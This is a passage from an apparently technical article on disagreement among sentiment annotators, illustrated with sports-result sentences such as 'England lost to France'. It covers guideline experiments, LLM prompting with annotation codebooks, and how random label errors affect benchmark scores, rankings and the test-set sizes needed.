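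| Stated feeling against implied one | 96% / 93% | 80% / 81% |
| Stated feeling | 100% / 100% | 88% / 89% |
| Perspective-dependent | 93% / 75% | 72% / 73% |
| Rhetorical question | 89% / 96% | 75% / 72% |
| Sarcasm | 100% / 86% | 80% / 82% |
| Prayer or request | 71% / 68% | 63% / 65% |
| Two opinion holders | 68% / 50% | 80% / 91% |
| Two targets | 64% / 50% | 78% / 89% |

The last two rows account for much of the fall in agreement. On both types, alpha was above 0.60 in the minimal group and just below 0.40 in the detailed group. Where the detailed rules called for "positive" or "negative", over 90% of the minimal group chose "mixed". In the detailed group, about half chose "mixed" and about 40% chose the required label. Judged by alpha alone, the minimal group would have looked like the better annotators, even though the researchers counted nearly all of its labels on these items as wrong.

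The minimal instructions may have encouraged the habit. Their only ambiguous example was "I liked the food, but the waiter was rude", labeled "mixed", and annotators could easily have applied that label to every sentence with a "but" in the middle. If they did, the experiment compared a simple rule with a complicated one on these two types, and the simple rule produced more agreement.

### What the rule did to sports results

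The group with detailed instructions agreed more than the group with minimal instructions on only two types of sentence. One was perspective-dependent sentences, where alpha was slightly higher, at 0.48 against 0.46 (misprinted in the article as .046). In both groups, annotators repeated their own labels about 72% of the time. But the majority label matched the intended one for 26 of the 28 sentences in the detailed group, compared with 21 in the minimal group.

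These figures are compatible because a majority vote depends only on which label is most common, while alpha depends on whether each pair of annotators agrees. In the invented counts below, 53 people label "Norway lost to Sweden" under each set of instructions, and the intended label is negative.

| Instructions | Negative | Neutral | Mixed | Majority | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
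| Minimal | 22 | 24 | 7 | neutral | 38% |
| Detailed | 29 | 17 | 7 | negative | 41% |

Seven people who would otherwise have answered "neutral" follow the rule. This changes the gold label, but most pairs of annotators still disagree. If only two people had switched, moving the count from 24–22 in favour of neutral to 24–22 in favour of negative, the gold label would still have changed and agreement would have stayed exactly the same. A guideline can therefore determine a benchmark's gold labels for match results even when nearly as many annotators disagree with those labels as before.

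The evidence for the shift itself is modest. Äyräväinen and colleagues did not test single types for significance because each has so few sentences. If the rule had no effect and five sentences changed sides at random, all five would move in the same direction one time in sixteen. The 28 sentences also include some with neutral and mixed intended labels, and they do not report bare results separately.

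The annotators' written comments explain some of the disagreement. One member of the detailed group, P30, remembered the rule well enough to cite both football examples. P30 still marked "Norway beat Sweden at the ice hockey" and "Norway lost to Sweden" as neutral, explaining that "these are factual statements not opinions" and that P30 had no interest in football, England or France. AmbiSent counts both answers as errors. They would be correct under the Nepali guideline of Baral and colleagues, which has annotators label the writer's sentiment and ignore the event.

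In the minimal group, P85 hesitated over a 40–0 win by the Lakers against the Rangers because it seemed positive for one set of fans, negative for the other, and also neutral. P100 thought the answer for a sentence about one team winning and another losing "could have been all four depending on who is reading it". P1 instead looked for positive and negative words, listing "won" as positive and "lost" as negative. For most results this shortcut gives the label the detailed rule requires, which may be why the minimal group's majority already matched 75% of the intended labels.

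Several annotators in both groups imagined themselves as the speaker and considered how they would feel. That works for "I'm relieved that they fired Jane", but for a bare sports result the annotator must first pick a team to support.

### Why more rules did not bring more agreement

Äyräväinen and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is that some rules clashed with people's intuitions, so only part of the group followed them. In the questionnaire, 36% of the detailed group agreed that the instructions went against their intuition and 47% disagreed. The group also split 45% to 45% on whether they had checked the instructions often. The other explanation is mental load. People had to keep nine rules in mind through 252 quick decisions, and many may have fallen back on something easier, such as counting positive and negative words.

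The first explanation has better support. The researchers separately analyzed the 28 members of the detailed group who matched at least 70% of the intended labels. These annotators had evidently read and understood most of the instructions, yet they too chose "mixed" about half the time when the rules required "positive" or "negative". The researchers inferred mental load from comments about the length of the task and from earlier psychological research, and did not measure it. The detailed group took longer over the first session, with a median of 62 minutes against 41, but careful reading would also take longer.

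Annotators probably resisted the rule for match results less than the rule for conflicting feelings because the match rule gives the same labels as the word-counting shortcut. Testing the opposite rule, that a bare result is neutral, would have been informative. That rule would have suited P30 and surprised P1, and it might have raised or lowered agreement.

The intended label for "England lost to France" is negative because the researchers decided that the wording should determine the label. The 93% match on perspective-dependent sentences therefore measures how far the majority adopted that decision, and is not evidence that "negative" is the better label. This is the experiment's most important limit, and the researchers accept that other projects may need other definitions.

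The sentences are also artificial and lack the context of a real tweet, such as a club's hashtag or a username, that might show which side the writer supports. Annotators in both groups agreed that this made the task harder. On real posts by supporters, where the writer's side is often clear, the detailed instructions might raise agreement or might be unnecessary.

The results also do not show what trained staff would do. Crowdworkers earn more per hour if they work fast, which gives them a reason to skim long instructions. But training does not guarantee agreement. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students classify the evaluative language in TED talks, sentence by sentence. The students spent a semester practising, worked from written guidelines and had to mark purely factual sentences as non-evaluative, but they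 still did not reach high agreement. Professionals might do better, since none of the students was a native speaker of English and they had no time for the discussions annotators usually use to settle their differences.

### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Whether low agreement is a failure depends on what the labels are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two purposes in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive annotation collects annotators' own readings. Prescriptive annotation has them apply the reading given in the guideline, whether or not they share it. A descriptive project might ask "How does this sentence strike you?" and keep all the answers. A prescriptive project would state that a result reported without comment is neutral, or that a loss is negative, and treat any other answer as an error.

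Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general. A company that wants a classifier to apply its own policy needs prescriptive labels, and disagreement then means that annotators misapplied the guideline or that the guideline has a gap. Outsiders can also read the guideline and object to it. But somebody must choose a single reading to enforce, and no guideline covers every case.

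Descriptive labels show how opinion is distributed, but when one label differs from the rest, nobody can tell from it whether the annotator held an unusual view or clicked the wrong button. Agreement scores then measure how subjective the task is and are of little use for judging the quality of the work. Taking a majority vote discards the minority readings that the project set out to collect.

A descriptive project must also decide whom its annotators represent. In AmbiSent, 58 of the 106 annotators were native speakers of the English spoken in England. If some of them read "England lost to France" as England supporters, the share of "negative" labels would depend on where the annotators came from, and might be different in a French sample. The detailed instructions remove this problem in principle, because the words "lost to" are the same for every reader.

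Most sentiment datasets do not fit clearly into this scheme. Röttger and colleagues argue that a dataset that does not address subjectivity neither records a range of beliefs nor applies one belief consistently. AmbiSent's minimal instructions, which are modeled on common practice, have this problem. They tell annotators to be objective, which discourages personal readings, but do not define the objective answer. The detailed instructions are prescriptive, but the researchers also released soft labels, so the data can still be used descriptively.

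Röttger and colleagues also ran an experiment, in which detailed instructions greatly improved agreement. They randomly assigned annotators to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech.

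| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive question, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group is the closest counterpart to AmbiSent's minimal group. Its members were told what kind of answer to give but not how to find it, and they agreed no more than people who gave their personal opinions. Full guidelines raised kappa from 0.15 to 0.78.

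The tasks differ in ways that could explain why the same remedy failed in AmbiSent. The hate-speech annotators chose between two labels using the criteria for a single concept, whereas the AmbiSent annotators chose among four and needed a separate rule for each type of sentence. Perhaps more important, the hate-speech annotators had almost no shared reading before they saw the guidelines, so there was little agreement to lose. AmbiSent's minimal group already agreed fairly well, at 0.59, and on some types the detailed rules contradicted the reading they shared. On this account, a guideline raises agreement most where intuitions are scattered and can lower it where intuitions are uniform but differ from the rule. Match results lie in between, because some annotators look at the words, others look for an opinion, and some probably look for their own team.

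### Language models with increasingly detailed guidelines

Long instructions might help language models more than crowdworkers, who tire of them. *LLMs for Targeted Sentiment in News Headlines* (Juroš, Majer and Šnajder, 2024) tested this on sentiment towards a named person, place or organisation. Its main dataset, STONE, contains 2,855 Croatian headlines. Six annotators labelled each headline as positive, neutral or negative under detailed, prescriptive guidelines, but their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.416. Agreement was slightly higher, at 0.459, on a Polish set of headlines with vaguer guidelines, although differences in the headlines themselves may be responsible.

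Juroš and colleagues first gave six models a short prompt that named the task and the three labels. On STONE, the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of 65.9, while a much smaller Croatian model trained on 1,614 STONE headlines scored 74.9. On four other sets of headlines, whose annotators had worked more descriptively, the best prompted model beat the trained one by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Juroš and colleagues suggest that the short prompt matched the loose instructions behind those labels but conveyed none of STONE's rules, which the trained model could learn from examples.

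They then turned STONE's own guidelines into six prompts of increasing detail and tested each on the 462 test headlines. The table gives the F1 scores. The last column is the plain average of the other six.

| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Neural Chat | Llama 3 | Gemma | Phi-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task and labels | 65.9 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 48.4 | 43.5 | 55.2 |
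| 2. Adds a definition | 64.3 | 58.3 | 61.2 | 50.9 | 48.8 | 40.6 | 54.0 |
| 3. Concise rules | 69.9 | 65.7 | 61.5 | 52.9 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 58.3 |
| 4. Full rules, no examples | 70.2 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 51.9 | 53.1 | 43.6 | 57.7 |
| 5. Full rules with examples | 66.8 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 60.6 | 59.3 | 49.4 | 59.9 |
| 6. The annotators' own text | 68.2 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 61.9 | 59.4 | 46.3 | 60.5 |

More detailed prompts helped on average, raising scores by about five points from the first prompt to the last. Adding only a definition of sentiment didn't help. GPT-4 Turbo improved when the prompt included rules, but got worse when examples were added. Llama 3 barely changed with rules, but gained almost nine points with examples. With 462 headlines, a score near 70 has a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so the best prompt for any one model is uncertain. No language model matched the trained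 Croatian model's score of 74.9 with any prompt. The models scored highest on headlines where all six annotators had agreed, and generally lowest where the annotators were split.

STONE's annotators had to separate bad things an entity does from bad things that happen to it, a rule that affects how they label defeats. A fraudster in a headline about her prison sentence gets a negative label, but Indonesia gets a neutral label in a headline about an earthquake that killed 46 people there. If a defeat is something that happens to a team, "Germany lost to France" is neutral towards Germany. The guideline also makes positive actions a reason for a positive label, so "France beat Germany" would be positive towards France and neutral towards Germany. But someone could equally argue that losing is something the German team did, by playing badly, which would make the label negative. None of the six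 prompts, including the longest, has a sports result among its worked examples, so annotators and models have to guess which part of the rule applies.

The experiment has other weaknesses, some of which Juroš and colleagues point out. They varied the prompt on a single dataset, in a language that the smaller models may not handle well, and all six models are now old. They also sent headlines to the two GPT models in batches, which lowered performance in early tests.

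The closest later tests come from outside sentiment analysis. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four small open models classify political events in news reports. The categories draw fine distinctions. For example, a man's hunger strike counts as a threat when he announces it, a protest when he carries it out and a concession when he ends it. Average macro-F1 over the 15 categories was 0.457 when the prompt contained only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with examples and rules for borderline cases. When the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, the same additions raised the score only from 0.893 to 0.914. By analogy, a guideline should matter little for "I like warm summer evenings" and a good deal for a bare sports result, where the category name alone does not settle the answer.

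He and colleagues also found that better scores did not mean the models were reliably applying the rules. Reversing only the order of the entries in the detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the answers on a subset of 312 examples. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) raises the related possibility that a model given a full codebook still relies on the idea of a category it learned in training. If so, a model could keep labelling defeats negative even when the prompt defines them as neutral.

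Results for larger and newer models are more encouraging. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) tested GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models on marking the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in biomedical abstracts. Adding the original human guidelines to the prompt improved the results, and models that reason before answering did better than those that do not. Smaller models had followed the guidelines erratically in a pilot. Kim and colleagues then had a model compare its errors on ten documents with the gold labels and write new rules to fix them. This showed promise but left much room for improvement. Domain experts have largely settled the conventions for this task, such as where the name of a disease begins and ends. A sentiment guideline could just as easily set a convention for match results, but its writers would first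 have to choose one.

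## Telling ambiguous sentences from labelling mistakes

A written convention for match results would settle only some disagreements, because annotators differ for several reasons. If a guideline asks for the writer's attitude and an annotator marks "What a win, I'm so proud of this team" as negative, that label is a mistake the annotator would correct if somebody pointed it out.

One annotator labels "Norway lost to Sweden" negative because of the word "lost", and another labels it neutral because the writer gives no opinion. They understand the sentence in the same way but apply different labelling rules. "Unbelievable goalkeeping tonight" is praise if the goalkeeper conceded nothing and sarcasm if he conceded five, so two annotators who follow the same rule with equal care can disagree about what the writer meant. They would need more context, rather than a more detailed rule, to resolve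 the disagreement.

Like the Norway example, "England lost to France" has a clear meaning. It seems ambiguous only when the guideline doesn't specify how to label results.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model that separately estimates how difficult a text is, how an annotator leans, and how much labels vary with circumstances. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the annotator was sloppy, misunderstood the instructions or had trouble with the interface, and as legitimate variation otherwise. On this view, calling a defeat negative is a mistake if the guideline defines results as neutral, and legitimate if it does not mention them.

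### Repeat labels, more annotators and reasons

Researchers can't tell from a split vote alone whether a sentence is ambiguous or someone mislabelled it. They can ask the same people again, ask more people, or ask for reasons, and ambiguity and mistakes should produce different patterns in the responses.

| Cause | Same person labels the text again | Many more people label it | Annotators explain their labels |
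|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | usually corrects it | the wrong label stays rare | the annotator withdraws the label |
| Different rules | usually repeats it | the split remains, with the same people on each side for similar sentences | each cites a rule |
| Two readings | may repeat or switch | the split remains, but people change sides from one sentence to the next | each describes a different meaning |

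The largest test of repeat labelling is *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016), which analysed more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same annotator or by two different ones. One person supplied over 95% of the Spanish labels and labelled 40,116 tweets twice, but the alpha between the two sets of labels was only 0.244. Someone who consistently applied an unusual rule would have scored far higher, so the likely cause is careless work.

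The German tweets show a different pattern. Two annotators labelled over 90% of them, with self-agreement alphas of 0.590 and 0.760. Agreement between annotators was only 0.344. Mozetič and colleagues consider the first annotator's work poorer, which must be part of the explanation. But both annotators agreed with themselves much more than with each other, as one would expect if they drew the line between the labels in different places.

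Inconsistency is weaker evidence of carelessness when the text is difficult. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), crowdworkers rating the sentiment of single words and short phrases gave a different answer on 37% of the repeated items. They changed their answers more often when the gap between the two ratings was longer. AmbiSent's annotators gave the same label twice much less often on perspective-dependent sentences than on those with a stated feeling. Carelessness alone would have made them inconsistent on both kinds of sentence.

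Adding annotators helps to identify slips, but a handful isn't enough. If 80% of all possible annotators would call a sentence neutral and the rest would call it negative, a panel of five would still split 3–2 about a quarter of the time. If opinion were divided equally, the panel would be unanimous one time in sixteen. With a panel of 50, researchers would rarely confuse the two cases. However, even with a very large panel, they can't distinguish a disagreement over rules from a disagreement over meaning unless they also look at how each person labelled similar sentences.

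The most direct way to tell the two apart is to ask annotators for their reasons. Štajner, Yenikent and Franco-Salvador (2021), in *Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users*, had three trained annotators decide whether posts were emotional. All three agreed on only 53% of the English posts. One disputed post, about football, begins "You just hit the nail on the head!" and continues "They have Kante so he's not going to get much playing time." The researchers talked with the annotators and found that people had focused on different parts of such posts or required different amounts of emotion to call a post emotional, so they were following different rules on points the guideline had not addressed.

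Explanations can also expose mistakes that look like differences of opinion. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another and explained each label. They then reviewed their own explanations and their colleagues'. Agreement, measured by alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the removal of labels that annotators rejected on reviewing their own work, and to 0.69 after the removal of those that colleagues rejected. The first increase is good evidence of mistakes, since people withdrew their own answers. The second is harder to interpret, because removing labels that other people reject raises agreement whether or not the labels were wrong.

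A second round of labelling can also bring annotators' rules closer together. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. On a subset of 250 texts, no two annotators' first scores had a correlation stronger than 0.24. When two of them scored the subset again, their new scores correlated at 0.678. This was higher than the correlation between each annotator's own old and new scores (0.579 and 0.419), which suggests that the two had moved towards a common standard.

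### The McGill tweets

Kenyon-Dean and colleagues wanted to know whether low agreement reflects poor annotators or difficult tweets. Their dataset, made at McGill University, contains 7,026 tweets, 1,752 of them about sport. Annotators had to answer eight of ten test questions correctly before starting, and the researchers kept only the work of those who scored at least 80% on further hidden questions.

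Kenyon-Dean and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to label tweets as positive, negative or objective, then measured its macro-F1 separately on tweets with different levels of annotator agreement. They reasoned that equal scores at every level would point to bad annotators, and unequal scores to a real difference between the tweets. The table gives their results, plus an added column showing how the votes would have split if every disagreement had been a random mistake.

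| Most votes for one label | Tweets | Share | Share expected from slips alone | Majority label is objective | Classifier's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 2,415 | 34.4% | 34% | 78% | 0.80 |
| 4 of 5 | 2,090 | 29.7% | 41% | 63% | 0.68 |
| 3 of 5 | 1,968 | 28.0% | 21% | 50% | 0.53 |
| 2 of 5 or fewer | 553 | 7.9% | 4% | no majority | not tested |

The fall from 0.80 to 0.53 is large, but it doesn't prove what the researchers inferred from it, because careless annotators can also lower scores. Suppose every tweet had one obvious label out of two, and each annotator missed it 15% of the time at random. The majority would almost never be wrong on a 5–0 tweet, but it would be wrong on 15% of the 3–2 tweets. A perfect classifier would then score about 85% on the 3–2 tweets, even though they were no harder to understand.

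The distribution of votes is better evidence. The added column shows the distribution expected if there are three labels, each tweet has one correct label, and every annotator has a 19% chance of picking a wrong one. That error rate reproduces the share of unanimous tweets. On those assumptions, 41% of tweets should have split 4–1, but only 29.7% did. Far more tweets than expected had just three votes for one label, or no majority. Disagreement is concentrated on particular tweets, so those tweets must be harder than the rest. A few very careless annotators would not explain the pattern if their work was spread randomly across the tweets.

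Kenyon-Dean and colleagues found similar levels of agreement on all five topics (sport, food, media, consumer technology and general tweets), so sport was not the source of the difficulty. They collected the sports tweets with keywords such as "hockey" and "spurs", which would match complaints about a coach and plans for the evening as well as results. Agreement on bare results could therefore be much lower than on sports tweets in general, but the published counts do not list bare results separately.

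Some tweets about sport are very easy to label. *Stance Detection on Tweets* (2018) had two annotators decide whether 700 tweets were for or against the Turkish football clubs Galatasaray and Fenerbahçe. They agreed on 686, or 98%. The task named the club, so they didn't have to choose which side's perspective to judge from, and it offered no neutral label, so they didn't have to decide whether a tweet expressed any attitude at all.

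### The boundary between neutral and polar labels

On most sentiment tasks annotators do have to make that decision, and many of their disagreements come from it. According to *SemEval-2013 Task 2* (2019), crowdworkers for the first SemEval Twitter contest tended to mix up "objective" and "neutral", so the organisers merged the two labels to avoid losing sentences. This removed the distinction between a text with no opinion and one whose opinion leans neither way.

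*Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent set of 996 Arabic tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. All three annotators chose the same sentiment label for 54.2% of the tweets, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.485. Of the disagreements, 67.8% were between neutral and either positive or negative.

That percentage is less striking than it looks, because two of the three possible pairs of labels include neutral. Annotators who confused all the labels equally would produce a figure of 67%. The evidence is stronger for the annotators' other task, labelling each tweet as for the target, against it or neither. "Neither" was the final label for only about 13% of tweets but was involved in 66% of the disagreements, compared with the 37% or so expected if disagreements had depended only on how common each label was.

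Agreement on sentiment also varied by subject, from a kappa of 0.346 for women driving to 0.596 for the school year, so the subject can affect agreement despite the McGill result. The subject may matter most when it changes how often people hint at an opinion without stating it.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found that annotators disagreed most at the same boundary, between negative and neutral, in tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana. Three students, all native speakers, labelled 3,565 tweets. Pairwise comparisons of their labels showed 1,448 disagreements between negative and neutral and 420 between positive and neutral, the next most common kind. Much of the gap is due to the scarcity of positive tweets. The students had a rule for the boundary between negative and neutral,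 under which factual statements about negative events are neutral and explicitly evaluative language is negative. They had also trained on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements before they began. "England lost to France" is neutral under this rule, but a tweet that reports a defeat in a bitter tone is still hard to label.

Some guidelines make it harder to tell ambiguous sentences from labelling mistakes. For *Negativity Spreads Faster* (2022), a study of political tweets in English, Spanish and Greek, annotators had to label tweets that state facts or give news as neutral, but label a tweet containing only a news headline by the sentiment of the news. A tweet consisting of the headline "England lost to France" is neutral under the first instruction and probably negative under the second. Two annotators who follow different instructions will disagree, though neither has made a mistake.

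### What averaging and discarding hide

The usual methods for turning annotators' votes into a gold label treat all disagreements alike. Under the SemEval-2017 averaging scheme, a taunt such as "Glad Germany are still such a mess" would be labelled neutral if two annotators called it strongly positive because the writer is happy, two called it strongly negative because the writer insults Germany, and one called it neutral. A fixture list that all five called neutral would get the same gold label.

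The result is also fragile. If the fifth person had chosen strongly positive or strongly negative, three of the five would have agreed, and the organisers would have accepted that label without averaging. A fifth vote for weakly positive would have left the label at neutral, because the average would have been 0.2, and Rosenthal and colleagues set the cut-off between neutral and the weak labels at 0.4 in either direction. Such splits must be rare, since most tweets don't provoke strong feelings in both directions, but averaging was common. In the 2016 contest, which used the same scheme, *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019) reports that the organisers averaged the votes in 7,928 cases.

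Discarding disputed texts avoids false neutrals but makes the test easier. STS-Gold lost 26.5% of its tweets this way. An older set, on the 2008 presidential debate between Obama and McCain, includes every vote, but most researchers who used it dropped the 33.6% of tweets on which fewer than two-thirds of annotators agreed. In the McGill data, keeping only tweets with a majority label removes 7.9%, requiring four votes out of five removes 35.9%, and requiring unanimity removes about 66%.

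The effect on scores can be large. The McGill classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.67 on all the tweets in the three-label test and 0.80 on the unanimous ones, so keeping only the unanimous tweets would raise the same program's score by 13 points. Štajner and colleagues found a similar difference with a stronger model. Its macro-F1 for recognising emotional posts was 95% on a test set of unanimous cases, 81% on a new set in which annotators had disagreed about half the posts, and 74% on posts that at least two annotators had marked as difficult. The new posts were collected a year later, so changes in topic may explain part of the fall.

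In real use, a company that tracks opinion about a club can't remove the tweets that five annotators would have disputed, because nobody has labelled them. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues tried to identify such tweets directly by giving annotators a "complicated" label for ambiguous or mixed sentiment, but a majority chose it for only 62 tweets. When the researchers gave this label to the disputed tweets as well and retrained the classifier, its F1 on the class was 0.16. Neither the annotators nor the classifier could reliably recognise in advance which tweets people would disagree about.

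### Information or careless work

Many researchers argue that disagreement is useful information. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five annotators label each of 10,753 tweets as offensive or not. They put a test tweet in every group of five tweets and threw out the group if the annotator got it wrong. They also removed annotators who got fewer than 70% of the test tweets right. Even so, 28% of the tweets split 3–2. The researchers read these tweets and found missing context, anger with no clear target and many rhetorical questions. They concluded that the annotators really did interpret the tweets differently.

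They also trained a classifier on 900 of the 3–2 tweets. It scored 0.639, against 0.746 for one trained on 900 unanimous tweets. With two equally common labels, guessing would score about 0.5, so the majority labels on the divided tweets were worse than the unanimous labels but far from random. Outside sentiment analysis, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of datasets in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

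Disagreement can also reflect who the annotators are. Xu, Theune and Braun (2024), in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, review evidence that annotators' political affiliation affects how they label political stances. Similarly, a majority vote on a sentence about a defeat could favour the club with more supporters among the annotators.

The evidence that carelessness causes disagreement is strongest where researchers have followed annotators over time. In the Setswana project, chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling without paying attention. Agreement varied little with a tweet's length or how clearly it was in Setswana, so the tweets had probably not become harder.

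Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to a shared frame of mind and to the students' deadlines. But the students also labelled the early batches, which had the highest agreement, closest together, and they might have discussed the tweets if they were working side by side. Relabelling the late batches under better conditions would show how much of the decline in agreement came from the labelling conditions. The researchers expect that agreement would rise substantially, but did not run this test.

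They also believe that disagreement between negative and neutral partly reflects indirect and ironic phrasing in Setswana political tweets, and they kept those tweets. This is a sensible compromise, because one dataset can contain both ambiguous tweets that careful annotators label differently and mistakes by careless annotators, such as one who contradicts himself on thousands of tweets.

In their comments, some AmbiSent annotators gave coherent reasons for opposite labels on bare results, which suggests that they disagreed mainly because they followed different labelling rules. A benchmark's makers can state a rule and check that annotators follow it, although stating one helped only slightly in AmbiSent. For "Unbelievable goalkeeping tonight", showing annotators the score would work better than stating a rule.

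## What random label errors do to scores and rankings

Suppose a benchmark's makers have settled every labelling rule, including the one for match results, and the only remaining label noise comes from slips. These slips are random label errors if they are equally likely on every text, regardless of what it says or how the models answer. Random label errors are the mildest kind of label noise, and their average effect on accuracy is simple to calculate.

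### The formula for two classes

Take a test with two labels, positive and negative. Each gold label is wrong with probability e, and a model's true accuracy, measured against perfect labels, is A. The model gains a point when it and the gold label are both right, which happens with probability A(1 − e). It also gains a point when both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. That happens with probability (1 − A)e. Adding the two gives:

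score = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + (1 − 2e)A

With 10% of the labels flipped at random, a model with a true accuracy of 92% scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.92, or 83.6%, and a 90% model scores 82.0%. Both lose about eight points and keep their order, but the gap shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.6. A perfect model scores 90%, while one that guesses at random scores 50% with or without the errors. According to *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015), symmetric errors only rescale and shift the loss that counts a model's mistakes. On average, the better of two models still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

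Random label errors can change the ranking of two close models on a single benchmark. Suppose models X and Y disagree on 80 texts, and X is right on 42 of them and Y on 38. If each gold label has a 10% chance of being wrong, Y scores higher than X about one time in five, and the two tie about one time in eight.

Anyone who knows e can rearrange the formula to estimate true accuracy as (score − e) ÷ (1 − 2e). If the result exceeds 100% by more than sampling error allows, either the estimate of e is too high or the errors are not random. For example, a model trained on the same annotators' labels may have learned to repeat their mistakes.

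### More classes, and other metrics

With K classes, a wrong gold label can be any of K − 1 others. If all of them are equally likely, a model that is wrong matches a wrong gold label only once in K − 1 times, and the formula becomes:

score = e ÷ (K − 1) + (1 − eK ÷ (K − 1))A

With three labels (positive, negative and neutral) and e at 10%, this is 0.05 + 0.85A. The 92% model scores 83.2% and the 90% model 81.5%, so the gap is 1.7 points.

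*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that errors of this kind keep any two models in order when the error rate e is below (K − 1)/K, which is two thirds for three classes. It also proves that if the error rate varies from text to text, or some wrong labels are more likely than others, the order changes for some models and datasets. Researchers often describe errors with a table that gives, for each correct label, the probability of every label an annotator might record, as *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) does. The guarantee holds only if all the off-diagonal entries are equal, and a rule that changes defeats from neutral to negative makes them unequal.

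The guarantee also doesn't cover macro-F1. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 texts, 100 are negative. Model X labels 140 texts negative, 80 of them correctly. Model Y labels 80 negative, 62 of them correctly. The table shows the expected scores with perfect labels and with 10% random label errors.

| Gold labels | X: accuracy | Y: accuracy | X: macro-F1 | Y: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 92.0% | 94.4% | 0.811 | 0.829 |
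| 10% random errors | 83.6% | 85.5% | 0.695 | 0.680 |

Y stays ahead on accuracy but falls behind on macro-F1. The errors turn about 90 of the 900 other texts into negatives and only 10 of the negatives into something else, so the number of negative gold labels rises from 100 to 180. Y uses the negative label sparingly, so it misses more of the added negatives than X does. Purely random errors can therefore reverse a ranking on macro-F1, and are most likely to do so when one class is rare.

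### How many more texts the errors cost

Researchers compare two models on the same texts with a paired test, which ignores every text on which the models agree. When the models disagree on a two-class text, exactly one of them matches the gold label, whether or not that label is correct. Random label errors therefore leave the number of disagreements unchanged but turn some of the better model's wins into wins for the other.

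Suppose classifier X is 92% accurate, classifier Y is 90% accurate, and they disagree on 80 of 1,000 texts. With perfect labels, X is right on 50 of the 80 and Y on 30. The usual paired test, McNemar's, divides X's lead by the square root of the number of disagreements, which gives 20 ÷ √80 = 2.24. Anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With 10% random label errors, the expected split is 48 to 32, so the result falls to 16 ÷ √80 = 1.79, which is not significant.

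Restoring the original strength of evidence requires a test set 1 ÷ (1 − 2e)² times as large, which here is 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56 times. With 1,563 texts, the models disagree on 125, the expected result is 75 to 50, and the statistic returns to 2.24. The table shows how the required size grows with the error rate, and its last column gives the number of texts needed to detect X's lead four times out of five.

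| Wrong labels | X scores | Y scores | Test set must grow by | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 1 | 1,570 |
| 5% | 87.8% | 86.0% | 1.23 | 1,940 |
| 10% | 83.6% | 82.0% | 1.56 | 2,450 |
| 20% | 75.2% | 74.0% | 2.78 | 4,360 |
| 30% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 6.25 | 9,810 |

With three classes, the factor at 10% is a little under 1.4. This calculation is less exact because both models can be wrong in different ways, and an error in the gold label can then make one of them look right.

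Only the texts on which two models disagree affect which is more accurate, so a tester can leave the others unlabelled. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) applied this to 108 comparisons among groups of candidate models. Labels for the texts on which at least two candidates disagreed were necessarily enough to settle every choice. But a calculation made before any labelling showed that 20% of the labels would be too few in 96 of the comparisons, and 30% was too few in 11. The shortcut does not work for F1 because, when both models call a text negative, its gold label still affects both F1 scores, usually by different amounts (*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, 2026).

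Leading models are often too close for the paired test to separate. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 361 of 10,000 film reviews wrong and GPT-5-chat got 374. That lead of 13 would be significant only if the two models disagreed on no more than about 40 reviews, which would require them to share about 95% of their mistakes. Even then, random label errors would shrink the lead.
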